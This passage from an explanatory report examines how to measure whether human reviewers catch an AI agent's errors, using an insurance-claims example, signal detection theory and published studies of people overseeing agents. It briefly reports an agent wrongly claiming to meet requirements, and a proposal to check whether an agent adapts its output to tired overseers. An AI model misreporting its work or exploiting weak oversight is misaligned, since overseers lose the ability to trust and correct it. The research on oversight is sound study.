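Reviews of related questions suggest that the gap is large. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) excluded 111 of 252 papers (44%) because they used "human-AI teaming" only to refer to the performance of a system that included humans and AI, without describing the set-up further. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined 237 papers whose wording suggested claims about how AI explanations work for people, and found that only 54% had evaluated the explanations with people. The figure in the title is much lower because it is a percentage of all papers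 on explainable AI, including those that make no such claims.

For agents, *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) cites a systematic review in which only 15% of studies considered technical and human dimensions together. Human dimensions can include users' trust and satisfaction, so even these studies may not have measured whether a person improved the agent's decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is either largely conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks.

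Some papers only describe human involvement, while others try to measure its effect. Luo and Leon-Garcia explain how a person should review an agent's action, but a script gave the approvals in their tests. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes Tiered Agentic Oversight, a healthcare system with a separate study in which physicians gave corrective feedback on triage cases. Such feedback shows where physicians disagree with a system, but someone also has to check who was right. Shao and colleagues came closest to measuring a person's effect by comparing Collaborative Gym's agents with and without a person, although the person also brought extra information.

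Government registers mostly just describe AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's federal register and found that the register rarely specifies how workers learn to interpret a system's outputs or recognise its failures.

### Surveillance, targets and legal exposure

If a record is detailed enough to evaluate reviewers, managers could also use it to track every pause and phone call. Copies of what reviewers saw would duplicate claimants' medical and financial details. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are tamper-evident enough for an audit and minimal enough for privacy, with access based on each person's role. The insurer doesn't need webcam footage or a log of every keystroke to estimate a catch rate. It could store a reference to the version of the file the reviewer saw instead of copying it,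 and show managers results for the whole team rather than for each reviewer.

Catch rates for individual reviewers would often be too uncertain to use. If 20 reviewers share the riskiest 1,000 claims equally, each sees about 9 errors a month. A reviewer who catches 6 of them has a catch rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%, so a ranking of reviewers by catch rate would mostly reflect luck.

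Turning these measures into targets would also make them less reliable. If the insurer expected every reviewer to overturn 14% of risky claims, a reviewer could comply by overturning claims at random, which would raise the number of errors from 180 to 271. A minimum of 6 minutes per file would encourage people to leave files open, while targets for speed would encourage them to rush. In their study of Canada's register, Das and colleagues warn that when software reorganises work, employers may assess staff on throughput rather than judgement. The insurer should use these measures to decide how many cases to send to reviewers and what to show them, but not to set bonuses.

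Legal exposure gives organisations a reason not to measure how well reviewers perform. If the insurer's own records show that reviewers miss 30% of the errors in risky claims, a claimant's lawyer can ask why the insurer didn't act. Organisations may also avoid questions by changing how they classify a system. Das and colleagues traced 28 systems in the US inventories that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but not as high-impact in 2025, so the agencies no longer had to answer questions about monitoring and appeals. The agencies gave no explanation for 18 of the 28. This doesn't establish a motive, but organisations have an incentive to reclassify a system when doing so removes a reporting duty.

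Having no records is risky too, because an insurer that says a person meaningfully reviewed a claim may have to prove it, and the legally required logs may not be enough. Poor records are even worse for the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can scapegoat overseers for failures that designers or managers caused. If a wrong payment is discovered and the log contains only the reviewer's click, she will struggle to show that she had only 2 minutes for the file and that the changed bank account never appeared on her screen.

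## Testing whether human oversight works

Good records would show the insurer what its reviewers saw and did, but usually not whether they were right, because most real claims arrive without a known right answer. The insurer can instead test reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls human oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). To check this, an organisation has to measure how well its overseers tell wrong decisions from right ones, and whether outcomes are better with them than without them.

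Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a trade-off in checking human oversight under the EU AI Act. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests of real overseers take a lot of resources. Planting errors for overseers to catch is one of the less resource-intensive tests.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among an overseer's cases to see whether the overseer catches it. The insurer could take 50 settled claims and change each one to reproduce a kind of mistake the example agent makes, such as paying for an item the policy excludes. Software would add these claims to the reviewers' queues and block any payment on them. Reviewers should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not which claims are planted.

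If reviewers reject 35 of the 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. The test takes 5 hours of reviewing time and is precise enough to rule out the 40% rate assumed for reviewers who check everything.

The insurer should spread the planted errors over the full three months. Reviewers see 3,000 risky claims in that time, so 50 planted errors raise the share of wrong decisions from 18% to about 19%. Putting all 50 into one week would raise that week's share to about 32%, and reviewers who keep finding mistakes may start to look harder than usual.

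The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. If the insurer plants only missing signatures, the test won't show how well reviewers catch forged invoices. The insurer should plant several kinds of error and report the catch rate for each.

### Oversight as signal detection

A reviewer who rejected every claim would catch all 50 planted errors. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the same problem in a memory test. If the test contains only faces that people have seen before, someone who remembers none of them can score 100% by always answering "yes". The insurer therefore also needs to measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. If experts confirm that 200 of the agent's real decisions were correct, and reviewers had overturned 4 of them, the rate is 2%.

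Signal detection theory sorts these results into four outcomes:

- Hit: the reviewer rejects a wrong decision (35 of 50).
- Miss: the reviewer accepts a wrong decision (15 of 50).
- False alarm: the reviewer rejects a correct decision (4 of 200).
- Correct acceptance: the reviewer accepts a correct decision (196 of 200).

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people detect faint signals. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for an AI system's errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments in which people check information that AI has extracted.

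In the theory, every decision gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions vary at random, but wrong decisions look more suspicious on average. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct decisions, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

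where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, these reviewers have a d′ of about 2.6. If they caught only 40% of errors, with the same false alarms, d′ would be about 1.8. A d′ of 0 would mean that they couldn't tell wrong decisions from correct ones at all.

An override rate depends on this ability, the reviewers' threshold and the agent's error rate. The table shows what different reviewers would do with the riskiest 1,000 claims.

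| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | d′ | Decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed for these claims | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 142 | 70 |
| Less able, with the same override rate | 56% | 5% | 1.8 | 142 | 120 |
| Less able and very strict | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 209 | 137 |
| Less able and reluctant to object | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 88 | 124 |

Telling reviewers to be stricter changes only their threshold. At a d′ of 1.8, no threshold would leave fewer than about 119 errors, so to go lower the insurer would have to help reviewers recognise errors, perhaps by giving them more time or better evidence. The threshold matters more for the full caseload, where reviewers with the same d′ leave 374 errors if they overturn 2% of correct decisions but would leave about 277 if they objected only when very sure. An acceptance rate, such as the 93% for Claude Code's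 permission prompts, isn't enough to determine either the reviewers' ability or their threshold.

The calculation assumes that impressions of wrong and correct decisions follow normal curves with the same spread. It is also imprecise because there were only 4 false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 2.0 to 3.1. Langer, Baum and Schlicker add that people who look for unfair decisions have to choose a standard of fairness first, because a hit can't be defined without one.

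### Comparing decisions with and without people

When errors are rare, even reviewers with a respectable d′ can make results worse, as they do when they check all of the example agent's decisions. The insurer therefore also needs to compare the results of the AI alone, people alone, and both together.

An insurer that already uses an AI agent mainly needs to compare reviewers and the agent working together with the agent alone, because that shows whether the reviewers help. Comparing people alone with the agent alone shows which is better if the insurer can have only one.

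Random assignment gives each claim the same chance of review, so the insurer can fairly compare reviewed claims with unreviewed ones. Without it, the reviewers would seem to do harm because they receive the difficult cases. After review, 7% of the risky claims still have the wrong outcome, against 1.3% of unreviewed claims.

For the risky claims, the insurer would compare an error rate of 18% without review with one of 7% after it. With about 140 claims in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Full review raises the error rate from 3% to about 3.7%, and detecting that increase would take about 9,300 claims in each group. In both trials, experts who don't know which claims were reviewed must establish the right answer for every claim. They should do so before the insurer pays or refuses the unreviewed claims, so that the trial doesn't harm claimants.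 Such a trial would produce the evidence that Green wants from government agencies before they rely on human oversight.

### What experiments on human-AI decisions found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The paper reports results in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

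People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone, although chance could explain the gain.

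The result depended most on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed either one alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review had crowdworkers do several tasks with AI that was equally accurate in each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Both |
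|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A company that made only the first comparison would conclude that the arrangement worked. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

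These experiments mostly predate generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 2026, and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the effect sizes come from comparisons that include AI working alone, so much less of the evidence addresses whether people improve on generative AI's own results. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' own checks were small.

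Neither average measures a particular reviewer's performance, and results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, which is a different job from stepping in only on selected cases. The insurer's reviewers may be worse than the agent on ordinary claims but better on risky ones, in which case selective review is the right arrangement.

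Automation bias is one likely reason for the losses. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, it is especially likely when a system is reliable, because people then have good reason to pay attention to something else. After a long period without trouble, they may develop "learned carelessness". A reviewer of the example agent's ordinary claims would encounter one error in every 75 files, or one every 7.5 hours of reading.

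### People supervising agents

People who oversee an AI agent often see finished work that looks right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how 36 Python programmers handled this in a laboratory. Most rated their own skill as intermediate. Each programmer used a coding agent for six small tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code had a defect that made automatic checks fail. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

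Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was nearly as high as when they succeeded. Asking overseers how confident they are would therefore reveal little about whether they had fixed a defect.

Time was a better indicator of whether participants fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of this gap must come from the repair itself, so it doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects. Those who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats frequent typing as a sign of careful oversight could therefore rate less careful reviewers higher.

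More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A better display doesn't necessarily help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could correct Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans, as it worked. When they asked it whether annual aquarium passes were cheaper than day tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

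In the last study, 12 other employees judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either a display like Magentic-UI's or a new one. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

The published averages imply that, in signal detection terms, the small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms (correct answers rejected). Participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but they also rejected 2 correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. With the new display they found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks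 contributed to this confidence, because the marks also appeared next to requirements that the agent had wrongly claimed to meet.

Both studies were small, and the results didn't affect the participants. But the findings are consistent with Anthropic's much larger test, in which few paid testers refused a planted dangerous command.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

These results show that overseers miss errors, but an organisation also has to know why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The insurer could run the checks in the last column.

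| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a claims reviewer could fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would really avert the harm | The payment leaves before she can refuse it | Refuse a test payment and confirm that no money moves |
| Knowledge of the situation | Enough understanding to see the risk and know what to do | She can't tell that an invoice is forged | Compare catch rates with and without extra evidence |
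| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She is too tired to keep reading | Compare catch rates early and late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | She approves quickly to meet a target | Compare catch rates with and without the target |

According to the paper, a person who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. By this reasoning, a reviewer who approved a payment isn't to blame for it if she could not have known that the bank account had been changed. Overseers seem to feel this difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants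 who had a meaningful choice.

The programmers who missed silent defects had causal power, because they could edit the code, but they mainly lacked knowledge of the situation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had. Skilled programmers did better, which fits this explanation.

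Anthropic's testers needed only to refuse. They did so less often late in a session, which may reflect a loss of self-control.

An overseer's intentions depend partly on how the employer designs the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, so they are better evidence of what keeps people motivated than of what works.

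Accountability can also discourage objections. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* notes that people who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass. In signal detection terms, the reporting requirement raises the reviewer's threshold for objecting but doesn't change d′, the ability to tell good outputs from bad, whereas missing evidence lowers d′. An insurer that measures both hits and false alarms can therefore get some idea of which problem to fix, though a tired reviewer who approves without reading could show both a higher threshold and a lower d′.

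The conditions are less useful for deciding whether oversight is good enough. They require "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, which is deliberately vague because different contexts need different amounts. A reviewer could seem to meet all four conditions and still miss 30% of errors. The insurer has to measure the catch rate and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

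Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because working with an automated system weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. They therefore dispute an assumption behind most remedies, that an overseer who is good at the job today will still be good at it next year.

The argument extends the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When an agent does the routine work, the person practises less and loses skill. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, the person also starts approving its work quickly and out of habit, and loses track of what it is doing. The rare, difficult cases left for the person then require the skill and attention the person has lost. A more capable agent makes this worse, since it gives the person less to do between failures.

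Mitchell and colleagues support this with research linking extended AI use to loss of skill and weaker critical thinking. They cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Developers report feeling distant from the code they have to review. Some assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

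This evidence supports the claim that attention fades within a session. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The tasks differed in difficulty and the smaller group had only six people, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task.

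The claim that overseers lose skill over months or years has weaker support. Brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure how many of an agent's errors someone would catch. Reports of rusty skills come from people who delegate their work, so they don't show whether oversight itself erodes skill. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign claims handlers either to review the agent or to decide claims themselves for six months, then give both groups the same planted errors to find. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for empirical research on degradation in different settings.

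They also answer the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while tracking a plan with many steps. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up.

In the programming experiment, participants who often delegated work to agents caught no more defects than others, so using agents doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to oversee them. But catch rates rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the rise, and there was no comparison group without feedback. Still, people may get better at oversight if they learn which errors they missed.

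Others object that the problem lies in the tools, and that better explanations, displays and logs would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display can fix fatigue after hours of approvals. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that increased users' confidence but did not help them catch more errors, which supports this reply.

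The objection still has force where people lack information. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more than a short description of the action. Research on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but it can't show that the explanations caused the gain. Tools seem most likely to help if they give overseers new facts, but they can't replace rest, practice or a manageable workload.

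### Remedies and the evidence for them

Experiments partly support having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. A person who sees the answer first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, making people think about a case for some time before they decide seems to reduce this effect, although they like such systems less. Recording the reviewer's first answer, the agent's saved answer and the final answer also provides data for the three-way comparison of how the reviewer does alone, how the agent does alone and how they do together. However, the reviewer has to do the whole job, which is possible for a claim but hardly for a program that an agent took hours to write. The insurer might therefore reserve this method for a random share of the risky claims.

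**Dividing the work.** People and AI can each do the parts they are better at, so the person doesn't have to redo the AI's whole decision. *AutoAnalysis* links this division to better results, including when compared with the better of the two working alone, but doesn't show that the division causes them. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In a related method, the AI offers a set of possible answers that is very likely to contain the right one, and a person chooses only when the set has more than one answer. In experiments, this improved accuracy on some tasks.

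**Training on the system's errors.** Practising on an automated system's mistakes can help people recognise them, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits as inconsistent across studies. The rise from 28% to 51% in the programming experiment is encouraging, and once the insurer has planted errors, giving feedback on them takes little extra work.

Planted errors can measure how well human oversight works, but the evidence that they keep people alert is weak. In the programming experiment, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before encountering a visible failure and 40% afterwards. Any extra vigilance seemed to fade after one correct task. The insurer might therefore have to plant errors often and tell reviewers promptly when they miss one. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

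Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task unaided, so that they keep the skill to judge the agent's work. This is still a proposal. The programming experiment supports the premise that skill helps, but it didn't test whether practice preserves it. If claims handlers decided some cases unaided, their decisions would at least provide a human baseline for evaluating the agent.

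**Rotation, breaks and shifts** are also proposals, based on older research into fatigue. The low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers late in a session is a reason to try them, but nobody in that test took a scheduled break or changed tasks. After a rotation, though, the new overseer may not know what the agent did an hour earlier.

**Batching** lets the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. A person could then notice that several harmless-looking steps add up to harm, or that most of the declined meetings were with students. Mitchell and colleagues expect batching to help people judge related actions, but they report no effect on catch rates. It would not suit irreversible actions unless the software holds them all until the review. A large batch could also tempt a reviewer to skim.

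Mitchell and colleagues present two further measures as new proposals. One tracks whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise, since an overseer who stops asking questions may no longer be reviewing the work. The other checks whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could indicate that the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

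An insurer could test any of these remedies by randomly assigning reviewers to use it or not, then comparing the two groups' hits and false alarms on the same planted cases. It would need about 290 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. Spread over a year, that is about 48 errors a month across both groups, which would take roughly 5 hours a month to review. Insurers that use similar agents could get the answer sooner by running the same trial and pooling their results.
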